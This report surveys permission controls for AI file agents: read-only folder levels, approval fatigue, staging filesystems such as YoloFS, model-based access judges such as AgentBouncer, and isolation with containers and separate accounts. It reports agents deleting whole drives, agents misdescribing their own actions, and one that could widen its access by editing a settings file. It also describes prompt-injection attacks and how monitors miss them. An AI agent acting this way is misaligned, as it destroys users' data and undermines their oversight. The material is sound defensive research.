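A tool's maker might hesitate to label a folder "read-only" if a script could still change it, as one can in Anthropic's read-only mode for Code sessions on the user's own computer. This concern is reasonable, especially for tools without a sandbox, but it doesn't explain why Cowork lacks the option.

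In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* listed three ways Cowork could make a folder available to its virtual machine: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. It presented them as a way to control risk. Anthropic's help pages for ordinary users describe a prompt to approve deletions but no choice among the three modes. A folder connected in the ordinary way was therefore probably read-write without deletion until the user approved a deletion, though Anthropic does not confirm this.

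Cowork's move to the cloud should have made a read-only level easier to enforce, because the desktop app would only have to refuse requests to write to the folder. For months, Anthropic has apparently had the technical means to offer ordinary users read-only access, so its reason for not doing so probably isn't technical.

### The burden of more choices

Tsai wants macOS to offer read-only access so that apps don't have to ask for more access than they use. The developer Kevin Grant, whose post Tsai reproduces, objects to the number of choices Apple already added in the second beta of macOS 27.3. Grant doubts that apps handle every combination of permissions or that users understand what they mean. Grant would prefer each app to work out which combinations it needs, ideally just one, and explain them in terms users can understand.

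The number of possible combinations of permissions grows quickly. If an app uses five folders and the user can allow or refuse each one, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Adding a read-only option raises this to 3⁵ = 243. Apple still tells developers to make sure their apps can handle having access to only some folders.

This objection is weaker when a user connects a single folder to an agent, because there are only three options: no access, read-only, or read and write. The two developers' wishes are also compatible. An app that asked for read-only access to the Mail folder would present the one combination it needs, as Grant suggests.

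Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. That burden on users is a reason not to rely on sandboxes alone, but it is a poor reason to leave out a read-only switch, which a user could set once when connecting a folder.

A harder problem is that users may not commit themselves even when they have the choice. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, an automated check let some actions through and left the rest to the participant. Members of the third group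 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| How the group decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Average prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Decided what the automated check left to them | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Set their own rules first | 39.6% | 10.9 |

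The people who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Their "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered, as designed.

The result suggests that a maker can't expect much from adding a strict level to a menu that also offers "ask". Making every new folder read-only by default might protect more people, because they would have to act to reduce that protection. The simulation had no real stakes and the three designs differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless.

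### Approval fatigue

Agent makers often rely on permission prompts or automated checks instead of permission levels. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents, including Cowork and Codex, in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent permission prompts and a language model's review, which they could barely see or control.

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each permission prompt as they accumulate. Anthropic noticed it within weeks of launching Claude Code, which originally asked before every write, shell command and network connection. In spring 2026, the company reported that users approved about 93% of prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

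Most of the actions were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users weren't paying attention. But Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to look more closely at a whole plan than at one command. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope of a task before starting it.

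Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one in an ordinary permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify making an automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, and people may be more careful with their own files. But the stakes were equally low throughout a session, so low stakes don't explain why the testers became less careful.

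Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active terminal users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a harness should not treat them as a lasting preference. Participants were generally more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access, which suggests that some would welcome a read-only level.

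Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to make an informed decision. Some reports involved both.

In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex displayed a script containing several commands, with an option to stop asking for approval of the editing command. A user who chose that option to approve one small correction might also have approved later edits to other files.

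### Why a prompt does not replace a level

An approval prompt covers one action at one moment, and it protects the files only if the user understands the action and is paying attention. A permission level applies to every operation on the folder, even while the user is asleep. Zhang and colleagues recommend the long-established security principle of complete mediation, under which a system checks every access to a resource, not just the first.

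Suppose totals.py contains a mistake that would empty the invoice march.pdf. The user sees the prompt "python3 totals.py", approves it and loses the invoice. If the folder is read-only and the harness enforces that restriction on scripts, the write fails even if the user didn't notice the mistake.

Refusing the prompt may not protect the invoices either, because the agent can try another command with the same effect. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Making the folder read-only prevents the agent from changing the invoices by any method.

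Small lapses also add up over a long session. If a user caught 95% of harmful requests, and each decision were independent, the chance of missing at least one of 20 harmful requests would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An automated check isn't affected by fatigue, but it still evaluates actions one at a time and can miss harmful ones.

Permission prompts remain useful when a task requires writing to files, because an access level that allows a correction to totals.csv also allows a mistake. Limiting access can make these prompts more effective by reducing their number. When Anthropic added the sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%.

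Anthropic argues that office workers shouldn't have to judge shell commands. It says administrators should set an "absolute and always-on" boundary when an approval requires expertise that the typical user lacks. That reasoning supports a read-only level for Cowork users at least as strongly as it supports a virtual machine.

Cowork may have inherited from programming the assumption that users can review an agent's edits through version control. In Claude Code's auto mode, Claude can edit files inside a project without the automated check because, according to Anthropic's documentation, programmers can review the edits this way. Cowork uses the same underlying architecture, but an ordinary folder of invoices has no version history. The link between the two products' defaults is an inference, though it would explain why full write access seemed acceptable.

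### Choosing the folder as the user's control

Anthropic tells Cowork users, "You control which local files Claude can access." It advises them not to give Claude access to sensitive files, to make backups and to consider a dedicated working folder. Someone who copies eleven invoices into a new folder and connects only that folder risks only the copies. Using a separate folder takes one decision, requires no knowledge of permissions and limits both what Claude can read and what it can change. For a small task, it may protect the user better than read-only access to a large folder.

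Giving the agent a copy works less well for a shared archive or a folder that changes every day, because the user has to keep making new copies. Anthropic also holds users responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf. That would be easier to accept if users could let Claude read the original invoices without letting it change them.

Users also need to be able to revoke access they have granted. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner found that they could not do this for folders within Cowork. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions kept it and could use it again if reopened. As far as the researchers could tell, the only permanent remedies were operating system controls, where available, or uninstalling the app. Anthropic has since redesigned much of Cowork, so this may have changed.

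## Finer permissions enforced by the filesystem

A read-only level for the Invoices folder would give little protection if the script totals.py could still overwrite its files. Four research systems from 2026 set finer limits than connecting a folder does, and they differ mainly in what they check. YoloFS and AgentBouncer check file operations as programs attempt them, AC4A checks the agent's calls to other software, and a language-based approach checks the agent's code before it runs.

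### Why a check on file operations covers every program

To read or change a file, a program must send a request, called a system call, to the kernel (the core of the operating system). Different commands can lead to the same request. Zhong and colleagues mention four ways to delete a file: the commands "rm" and "unlink", an option of the search program "find", and a Python function. A command filter has to recognise each of them, plus any that its author didn't think of. A check on the request needs only the path and the operation, so it works equally well for a command, a script, and a program that the script starts.

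Most agent tools don't work this way yet. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares agent tools with operating systems and finds that the agent tools enforce limits tool by tool instead of on each running process.

YoloFS, a filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built for Linux, sits between the agent's commands and the real files. Each command, along with any program it starts, runs with YoloFS as its entire filesystem, so it can reach the real files only through YoloFS. These programs also can't change YoloFS's rules, answer a permission prompt or accept changes on the user's behalf, so a hijacked agent can't loosen its own limits.

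This protection depends on the harness sending the agent's work through YoloFS. In Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini, a hook (a small program that the harness runs before a tool call) routes every command through it. A built-in file tool that ran in the harness itself, outside the view, would bypass the check.

### Staging and snapshots in YoloFS

In an ordinary sandbox, a permitted change alters the real file immediately. YoloFS uses staging instead, which means that it holds the agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them:

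| What the agent does | What YoloFS does | What happens to the real file |
|---|---|---|
| Creates summary.txt | Puts the new file in a holding area | None exists yet |
| Changes totals.csv | Copies the file to the holding area and changes the copy | It stays as it was |
| Renames march.pdf | Records that the new name leads to the old file | It keeps its old name |
| Deletes march.pdf | Records that the path is now empty | It stays where it was |

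The agent's later commands run as if the changes had been made. At the end of the session, the user gets a list of the files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. The user can then commit the changes to the real files, discard them, or leave them in the holding area.

Unlike Cowork's deletion prompt, staging covers overwriting as well as deletion. It protects files only if the user looks at the list before committing. One list per session is easier to read than hundreds of prompts, but Zhong and colleagues did not test how carefully people would read it. Committing could also overwrite the user's own edits, for example if the user corrected totals.csv by hand while the agent's version was waiting.

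The holding area contains the combined result of all the agent's commands, so it is hard to tell which command made which change. YoloFS therefore takes a snapshot after each command by default and shows the agent what that command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot without losing the whole session's work. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned changes, so the user can still see what went wrong, and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

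Programmers already have tools with some of these abilities. Git can show and reverse changes, but it doesn't cover files outside the project or files the programmer has told it to ignore, which often include the sensitive ones. The agent can also delete the folder where Git keeps its history. Filesystems such as ZFS and Btrfs can take snapshots, but restoring one may also undo work the user did in the meantime. These filesystems also require the user to move existing files to a disk formatted for them, whereas YoloFS works on top of the existing filesystem.

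The extra layer adds little delay. In tests on a 1 GB file, YoloFS read and wrote within 2% of the speed of an ordinary Linux filesystem. In a trial with the Linux kernel source code, committing more than 100,000 files took an additional 3.5 seconds.

### Five policies for each path

Staging cannot undo a read. YoloFS therefore also lets the user assign one of five policies to any file or folder:

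| Policy | Reading a file | Running a program | Changing, adding or deleting files |
|---|---|---|---|
| allow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| write-ask | Yes | Yes | Asks the user |
| read-only | Yes | Yes | No |
| ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| deny | No | No | No |

A file without a policy of its own inherits the policy of the nearest folder above it that has one. Suppose the user sets Documents to "ask", the Invoices folder inside it to "read-only", a Summaries subfolder to "allow", and credentials.txt to "deny". The agent can read march.pdf in Invoices but not change it, because the file inherits "read-only" from that folder. It can save a summary in Summaries, but it can't open credentials.txt. If it tries to open a tax return elsewhere in Documents, the user gets a prompt.

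In YoloFS, a more specific policy can widen or narrow access. YoloFS's *Design and implementation* contrasts this with Landlock, a Linux feature that some agent sandboxes use. Landlock's rules can only add access, so a user cannot allow a folder and then deny one file inside it. Landlock also can't loosen the limits on a program that is already running.

Users of YoloFS don't have to predict all the access a task will need. When a program tries something that requires permission, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. If the user ran "python3 totals.py", the prompt would show that Python was trying to write to march.pdf, so the user wouldn't have to guess what the command would do. The user can allow or refuse the access once, or save the answer as a rule that also applies in later sessions on the same project. If the user doesn't answer in time,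 YoloFS refuses the access.

None of the five policies lets an agent add files to a folder without also letting it change or delete existing files. Staging partly makes up for this, since a deletion isn't final until the user commits it. File names are less well protected than contents. In the tests described below, agents could list folders outside the project without permission, and a name such as "redundancies-2027.xlsx" can reveal a lot.

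### A malicious build script, step by step

Programmers often build software from components that other people have written, and a build can run scripts that come with those components. Suppose one component contains a malicious script. The user has set the project folder to "allow" and kept the default for the rest of the home folder, which is "ask":

1. The agent runs the build command. YoloFS shows no prompt, because it does not judge commands.
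2. The malicious script tries to read the user's private key, a secret file that gives access to other computers. The key is in the home folder but outside the project, so YoloFS pauses the script and asks the user.
3. The user sees that a build script wants to read a private key, and refuses.
4. The script deletes a source file called utils.c. The project's policy allows this, so the file disappears from the agent's view, but the real file stays on the disk.
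5. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and reports the blocked read and the deleted file to the agent.
6. The agent recognises that a build should not delete source code, returns to the previous snapshot and tries a different component.
7. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits them.

If the agent misses the problem in step 6, the user can still catch it in step 7, but step 3 is the only chance to protect the key. If the user had allowed the read, the script could have sent the key to an attacker, and restoring a snapshot would not have undone the leak.

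### YoloFS with 11 destructive commands

Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents can correct themselves in this way. They prepared 11 small projects, each with a routine command that also did hidden damage. For example, a formatting command deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted source code. In three projects, the damage was visible in one readable script. In three others, the command went through a second script, and in two, through a chain of three or more steps. The last three used compiled programs without source code, which hid the damage best.

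The researchers ran Claude Code with and without YoloFS, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. They did not tell the agent to look out for damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other task, it took the compiled program apart, found the problem and asked the user what to do. Copilot also failed in 10. Gemini CLI failed in nine and could not run the command in the other two. Codex asked the user each time, but its prompts named only the command and not the hidden damage, so the researchers counted these cases as neither successes nor failures.

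With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In one of them, it saw that a command for checking code had deleted two files, considered this unusual and restored the earlier snapshot.

In the other three tasks, Claude accepted the damage because the changes seemed to fit the request. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. Claude mentioned the deletion but treated it as normal. In another, an installation script replaced the user's settings, and Claude judged the new ones "safe and expected for a dependency installation." The real files were still intact, so a user could have rejected these changes, but no user took part in the test. A user would have had to spot a mistake that Claude had already examined and considered harmless.

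The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. Zhong and colleagues kept them small to make unexpected changes easier for the agent to find. One missing file stands out in such a project, but it could easily go unnoticed among hundreds of legitimate changes to an archive of 10,000 invoices. Sonnet 4.6 dates from early 2026, and newer models might do better both with and without YoloFS.

### YoloFS with 112 routine tasks

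Zhong and colleagues also used their 112 small file tasks to measure how often each system interrupts the user during ordinary work. Each task was a single operation, and some of the files were reached through symbolic links. A program answered every permission prompt with "allow" and, where possible, "don't ask again".

| System | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
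| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

Most of the reduction in interruptions compared with Claude Code alone comes from work inside the project, where YoloFS never interrupted the user and Claude Code alone averaged 0.8 interruptions per task. Outside the project, YoloFS averaged 0.9 and Claude Code alone averaged 1.1. YoloFS can avoid interruptions inside the project because changes there remain reversible until the user commits them.

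Two features of the test probably favour YoloFS. The researchers told all the agents to use shell commands, and Claude Code asks for permission to run these more often than to read with its built-in tools. They also counted only interruptions that the agent had to wait for, which excludes the final review. If the user reviewed the changes after every task, YoloFS would need 1.4 interactions per task. In a long session, one review would cover many tasks, so the true number is somewhere between 1.4 and the figure that excludes reviews.

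### Where YoloFS cannot help

YoloFS runs only on Linux, and Zhong and colleagues designed it for coding agents. Most people who use office agents have a Mac or a Windows computer. This may matter less for Cowork, because it has also run scripts in a Linux virtual machine, where a similar filesystem could in principle work. Changes to the user's own folders would still have to go through a staging area on the user's computer.

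Committing and discarding affect only files. If a script sends an email or changes an online database, YoloFS cannot undo that. It also cannot control what the agent does with a file the user has let the agent read.

*Sandlock* (2026), a related design for Linux, deals with that last problem by dividing a task into stages. One stage can read private data without network access, while another can use the network but receives only what the first stage passes on. That would prevent a hidden instruction in an invoice from causing the whole folder to be uploaded, as long as the first stage passed on only a summary. Sandlock can also hold back a program's changes and then apply them, discard them or keep them for inspection.

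### A language model that judges each access

When YoloFS has no rule for an access, the user has to decide. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, describe a system from November 2026 that lets a language model decide instead. The Linux kernel pauses each relevant system call and passes it to AgentBouncer, which goes through these steps:

1. If the model has already judged the same request during the current task, AgentBouncer reuses the decision.
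2. Otherwise, it looks for the request in a list of 60 standing permissions, such as permission to run the system's own programs.
3. If the list doesn't cover the request, it checks whether the model has already approved a whole folder containing the file.
4. If none of this settles the matter, it sends the request to the model.

The model receives the user's task, the agent's current tool call, the agent's stated reason for it, and the requested access. It then judges whether the access is necessary and whether it is safe. It must refuse unsafe access even if the task seems to need it, and allow safe access that the task clearly needs. The less clear the need, the more certain the model must be that the access is safe before allowing it.

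AgentBouncer can therefore allow an access for one task and refuse it for another. For example, the agent has good reason to edit the shell's settings file if the user asks it to change where the shell looks for programs, but AgentBouncer should refuse the same edit if the user only wants a project's description updated. A fixed path policy can't make this distinction unless the user changes the policy for each task.

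Even simple programs make many system calls, so the first three steps are essential. An average task required 28,167 decisions, of which only 7.8 reached the model. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending every request to the model would take 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task. With those steps, the figures fall to 25 seconds and less than half a cent.

### AgentBouncer against 340 attacks

The researchers combined 85 malicious goals, such as stealing data or deleting system files, with real programming tasks. They delivered each goal to the agent in four ways: instructions inserted into the task, a tool with a hidden function, a malicious script already on the computer, and malicious code inside the project. They ran the resulting 340 attacks in isolated environments with decoy files. Both the agent and the judging model were GPT-5.6 Luna.

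Joos and Pradel compared AgentBouncer with several other defences. The table gives their results, along with those for a version of AgentBouncer that had no judging model and refused everything outside its standing permissions:

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent runs unsupervised | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules check each tool call | 28.8% | 63.5% |
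| LlamaGuard-Tool | A model classifies each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Drift | Models compare each tool call with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| AgentSentinel | A model checks events after they happen | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | A model checks accesses before they happen | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer without its model | Standing permissions only | 0% | 8.2% |

LlamaGuard-Tool stopped almost as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but it did so by blocking most tool calls, including harmless ones. Drift could not monitor what happened inside a tool, so it missed every attack hidden there. AgentSentinel could monitor those effects, but in 24 attacks it stopped the malicious program only after the program had done all its damage.

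The 60 standing permissions in the last row of the table don't include writing to the project, which almost every programming task requires, so that row does not prove that fixed rules can't work. A static policy that allowed those writes would presumably have let agents complete far more tasks, though it would also have exposed the project's files.

AgentBouncer failed to stop 36 of the 340 attacks. Most of these involved a step that isn't clearly harmful by itself, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Five of the 20 attempts to put malicious code in the shell's settings file succeeded because the model is told which file a program is trying to write to, but not what the program would write. Two attacks succeeded because of an earlier decision. In one of them, the model had approved a whole system folder when the agent needed a single file.

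An attacker can also mislead the judging model through instructions in the user's task, which the model receives even though it doesn't receive the output of tools. These attacks succeeded about 14% of the time, twice as often as the others.

AgentBouncer wrongly refused at least one request in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of all harmless calls failed as a result, because most programs can keep working after a refusal. For instance, the command that lists files shows a user's ID number if it can't look up the name.

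The supervision added a negligible $0.0036 to the average task, but it also added 47 seconds, a 79% increase in time. Someone waiting for an answer would notice the delay more than someone who leaves an agent to work alone.

AgentBouncer would probably give an ordinary user's invoices little protection from mistakes. Its instructions tell the model to allow access to files in the task's working folder. If a faulty script emptied march.pdf, the model would probably allow the write because the file is one the task is expected to use. AgentBouncer has no staging area from which to restore the old version. All 340 test cases were also deliberate attacks, whereas most causes in the 290 public reports were not.

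### Permissions for resources in AC4A

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines permissions for many kinds of software at once, including calendars, shopping websites and file storage. Each permission combines a resource, such as the events in June 2026 or the file report.txt in a certain folder, with an action, such as "read", "write" or "create".

The developer of each application defines its resources and actions and writes a function that works out which permissions a call needs. When the agent makes a call, AC4A compares those permissions with the ones the user has granted and blocks the call if any are missing.

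YoloFS's policies lack a separate "create" action, which would let an agent add a summary to Invoices without permission to change the files already there. Sharma and Grossman use a "create" action for calendars. Their file example has only "read" and "write", with "write" also covering creation and deletion, but a developer could define the actions differently. AC4A is less flexible about exceptions because permission for a folder currently covers everything inside it, so a user could not allow Invoices but exclude credentials.txt.

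Users can grant permissions in a dashboard or describe them in ordinary language for a model to translate. After a refusal, the agent can follow one of four modes:

- In Ask, it asks the user for the missing permission.
- In Skip, it looks for a way around the restricted resource or asks how to proceed.
- In Infer, a model proposes the permission and the user has to confirm it.
- In YOLO, a model grants the permission without asking.

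Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that YOLO provides no security beyond a log.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A with a simple game and with a flight booking that involved Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. In the booking, an agent with permission to read the calendar for June could not read July or add an event in June. This shows that AC4A can enforce such limits, but they did not measure how often it stops attacks or interferes with ordinary work.

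For files, AC4A's main weakness is that it relies on each application to describe its own calls correctly. If a developer's function lists one file for a call that reads ten, AC4A does not detect the error. Shell calls are especially hard to describe because a single call can run any script. AC4A's permissions also last until the user removes them, so an agent that needed write access for one correction could later use it to make an unwanted one.

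### Paths as tokens in a programming language

YoloFS and AgentBouncer act only when a program tries to open a file. Zhou and colleagues instead prevent the agent from writing a program that names a forbidden file. In their Haskell system, a program can open a file only with a token for a folder that contains it. The agent's developer creates the first token by choosing a top folder. After that, the agent's code can only narrow a token or pass it on.

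The agent's developer creates the first token by choosing a top folder. An agent can then give a second agent part of its work and a token for a single subfolder, and the second agent can't obtain a wider one. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the language guarantees a limit for every program that passes its checks, the limit also holds for programs that agents write.

The basic file functions let a program read a file, write to one and list a folder. They include no function for deleting files, although a program could still erase the contents of march.pdf by overwriting it. The developer decides which functions the agent may use, and could create a read-only level by leaving out the write function.

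The paper's benchmark tests the same technique for a different purpose, controlling where data can flow, so it doesn't show how well agents do everyday file work under these limits. It does suggest that current models can write acceptable code without much difficulty, since they failed to do so within the permitted number of attempts in only 7 of 2,688 runs.

### Who sets the limits, and when

| System | Who sets the policy | When | What it fails to stop |
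|---|---|---|---|
| YoloFS | The user | Before the task or when a program needs access, with a final review of changes | Leaks of files that the user has let the agent read, and damage that the user overlooks in the review |
| AgentBouncer | A language model, within a developer's standing permissions | When a program first attempts an access | Harmful changes to expected files, and harmful steps that look innocent |
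| AC4A | The user, or a model if the user lets it | Before the task or after a refusal | Accesses that an application describes wrongly, and misuse of permissions that the user has not removed |
| Language-based approach | The agent's developer | Before the agent's code runs | Damage to files that the agent has a token to change |

For a folder of invoices, YoloFS comes closest to what an ordinary user needs. It is the only one of the four that lets the user review the agent's changes before they reach the real files, and its read-only policy also applies to scripts. It takes more work than AgentBouncer because the user has to answer its prompts and read the final list of changes.

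The systems could also complement each other. AgentBouncer checks both files and network requests, and it can see the address and content of most requests. In one test, the model allowed a program to read a configuration file, which seemed harmless, but refused every attempt to send the contents to an unknown server. YoloFS has no equivalent protection once the user has approved a read. But if AgentBouncer allowed a script to empty march.pdf, YoloFS would still have the original.

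## Narrowing an agent's access with existing tools

YoloFS runs only on Linux, but Mac and Windows users can get some of the same protection from ordinary folders, containers and user accounts. The accountant with 10,000 files who wants a summary of 40 invoices has four options, listed from least to most effort: set up a dedicated folder for the task, give the agent copies instead of originals, use a read-only mount (which lets programs read a folder but not change it), or create a separate user account for the agent.

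| What the accountant does | Existing files the agent can read | Originals it can change or delete |
|---|---|---|
| Connects the whole folder | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Moves the 40 invoices to a dedicated folder | 40 | 40 |
| Puts copies of the 40 invoices there instead | 40 | 0 |
| Mounts the whole folder read-only | 10,000 | 0 |
| Gives a separate account read-only access to the whole folder | 10,000 | 0 |

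A setup that takes more effort doesn't always expose fewer files. If the accountant mounts the whole archive read-only, they don't have to pick out the invoices, but a hijacked agent could leak any of the 10,000 files. If they mount or share a folder that holds only the 40 invoices, the agent could leak only those 40.

The counts show what an agent could reach if each limit holds. Nobody appears to have measured how much any of these limits reduces the number of files people lose or leak.

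### Testing a limit with a harmless file

A mistyped path or a forgotten setting can leave a folder open without any warning, so each limit needs a test:

1. The user backs up anything important.
2. In the protected area, the user creates test.txt, a file containing only the words "blue teapot".
3. The user asks the agent to add a word to that file, or to read it if the agent should not be able to. The agent should try once with its file tool and once with a short script.
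4. The user opens the file to see whether it has changed.

A successful block produces an error such as "Permission denied". If the agent declines to try, the block hasn't been tested. The agent's description of the result isn't enough evidence, since some agents in the public reports falsely described what they had done. Where possible, the user should also run the same command by hand in the agent's container or account, to test the block without the model.

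The test should change one named file and delete nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how badly a deletion test can go. The products change often, so limits are worth testing again after an update.

### A dedicated folder

Anthropic suggests using a dedicated working folder instead of granting broad access. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, updated in August 2026, tells staff and students to connect only the folders a task needs and to keep financial records, passwords and personal documents out of them. The accountant can't fully follow that advice, because invoices are financial records, but can still leave out the other 9,960 files. Dartmouth also advises people to consult the data's owner when appropriate.

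Setting up the folder takes a minute. According to Anthropic's documentation as of December 2026, the "Start from scratch" option in Cowork creates a project with a new, empty folder.

The agent can still damage or leak the 40 invoices. The folder also protects the rest of the disk only if software enforces the boundary, as the desktop app does for Cowork's file tools. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a second user reports telling Codex to delete unnecessary files in the project folder. Codex began deleting files across the whole C: drive, and the user lost about 700 GB. Evidently, no software restricted Codex to the project folder.

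A narrow folder also makes the agent less useful. Anthropic's *Set up Claude Cowork to work the way you do* tells new users that Cowork is "at its best with access to your work". If the folder holds only 40 invoices, Claude can't follow the layout of last month's summary or look up a credit note that an invoice mentions. The accountant can add those files as needed. Moving originals out of an archive is more trouble, because someone has to put them back.

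To test the boundary, the accountant can put test.txt in the folder above the connected one and ask the agent what it contains.

### Copies in place of originals

The blog post *claude cowork guide* advises nervous beginners to duplicate a folder, connect the duplicate and work on the real folder only once they trust Claude. According to the post, this removes all worry about breaking something. That is about right if the copies are independent of the originals, but duplicating a folder doesn't keep its contents private. If the accountant duplicates the whole archive, the agent can still read 10,000 files, and a thief can use a stolen copy of a bank statement as easily as the original.

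Copies are a manual form of staging, with the accountant deciding which files should replace the originals.

A copied folder can contain links that lead back to the originals, like the junctions through which one developer lost 48,218 files. Before connecting a copy, a user can list its symbolic links by running "find . -type l" on a Mac, or its links and junctions by running "dir /al /s" on Windows. Neither command identifies hard links. The user can also change a word in one copied file and check that the original stays the same, and open a few of the copies, because files from online storage may be empty placeholders.

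Copying takes little work when the agent is writing a summary, since the accountant keeps the summary and deletes the copies. It is more trouble when the agent is editing files because, as with staging, replacing the original with the edited copy erases any correction the accountant has made to the original in the meantime.

### A read-only mount with an output folder

A container is an isolated environment where programs see only the files its user has provided. Docker, a widely used container program, can make a folder on the computer appear inside a container through a bind mount. According to Docker's *Bind mounts*, programs in the container can change the folder by default, but the "readonly" option prevents this.

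The accountant could start a container with two folders, one for reading and one for results:

```
docker run -it \
  --mount type=bind,src=/Users/ana/Invoices,dst=/source,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/Users/ana/Summaries,dst=/output \
  agent-image
```

Here "agent-image" stands for a template with the agent already installed. The agent reads the invoices in /source and saves its summary in /output. The limit applies to both file tools and scripts, so a faulty totals.py could ruin the earlier summaries in /output but not the invoices.

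Some details can weaken the protection:

- If the Invoices folder has another drive mounted inside it, that drive stays writable on Linux kernels older than version 5.12.
- Docker ignores the short form of the option, ":ro", for containers that it runs as managed services.
- The older "--volume" option creates an empty folder if the user mistypes the path to the invoices, whereas "--mount" stops with an error.

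The command "docker inspect" lists each mount, and the entry for /source should contain "RW": false. The accountant can then try to change test.txt from inside the container.

Anything in /source can still leak. The accountant can't simply disconnect the container from the network, because the agent has to contact the language model, so mounting a folder that contains only the 40 invoices is easier.

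A container is also less convenient than a folder. As Zhong and colleagues note, Docker fixes the set of visible folders when the container starts, so the accountant has to recreate the container to add the missing credit note. Any program the agent needs, such as Python, has to be in the container too.

The free program cco does much of this setup for Claude Code, Codex and several other coding agents. Its developer, nikvdp, explains in *cco* that a user can add a folder as read-only by putting ":ro" after its name. The folder where the user starts cco remains writable, so the accountant should start it in Summaries and add Invoices as read-only. By default, cco uses the operating system's sandbox if one is available, rather than Docker. That sandbox blocks most writing outside the project but lets the agent read the entire disk, so the accountant would need to choose Docker mode to hide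 other files.

Cco also turns off Claude Code's approval prompts by default and leaves the network open, which makes the choice of folders matter more. It gives the agent write access to any additional folders listed in a settings file in the project folder, so an agent that edited the file could presumably widen its own access in the next session.

These containers suit agents that run in a terminal, but they don't limit Cowork, because the Claude Desktop app opens connected folders from outside the container. In managed deployments, an administrator can instead list a folder as read-only, which Anthropic's *local access* recommends for data that Cowork should read but not change. Cowork users outside managed deployments need another method.

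### A separate user account

Cowork's access to a connected folder depends on what the user's account can reach. If that account can only read the invoices, Cowork should not be able to change them, even on a Pro plan. Anthropic does not describe this arrangement, so it needs careful testing.

The accountant would set it up as follows:

1. Create a second account without administrator rights.
2. Give that account permission to read the Invoices folder, and to both read and write in Summaries.
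3. Sign in to the second account, open the agent there and connect the two folders.

On a Mac, other accounts normally can't open the Documents folder, so the accountant would have to put the invoices somewhere both accounts can reach, such as the Shared folder. Other accounts can normally read but not change files the accountant puts there, so everyone else with an account on the computer could read the invoices too, unless the accountant changes the permissions.

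A separate account restricts more of the ways an agent can reach files than a container does. File tools, scripts, local MCP servers and any apps the agent operates on screen all run under that account, so the operating system applies the same limits to each. The agent also can't restore its own write permission, because the main account still owns the invoices. Microsoft's Windows preview creates such accounts automatically, but only for agents in its workspace.

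The second account can still open anything the computer shares among all users. Connectors belong to the user's Claude account, so Claude can still use a connected mailbox if the accountant signs in to the same Claude account. The accountant should also quit the desktop app in the main account before switching, in case a cloud session can reach the folders connected there.

This measure is the least convenient because the accountant has to switch accounts for each task, sign in to programs a second time and check that new invoices have the right permissions. Files the agent creates belong to the second account, so the main account may need permission to edit them.

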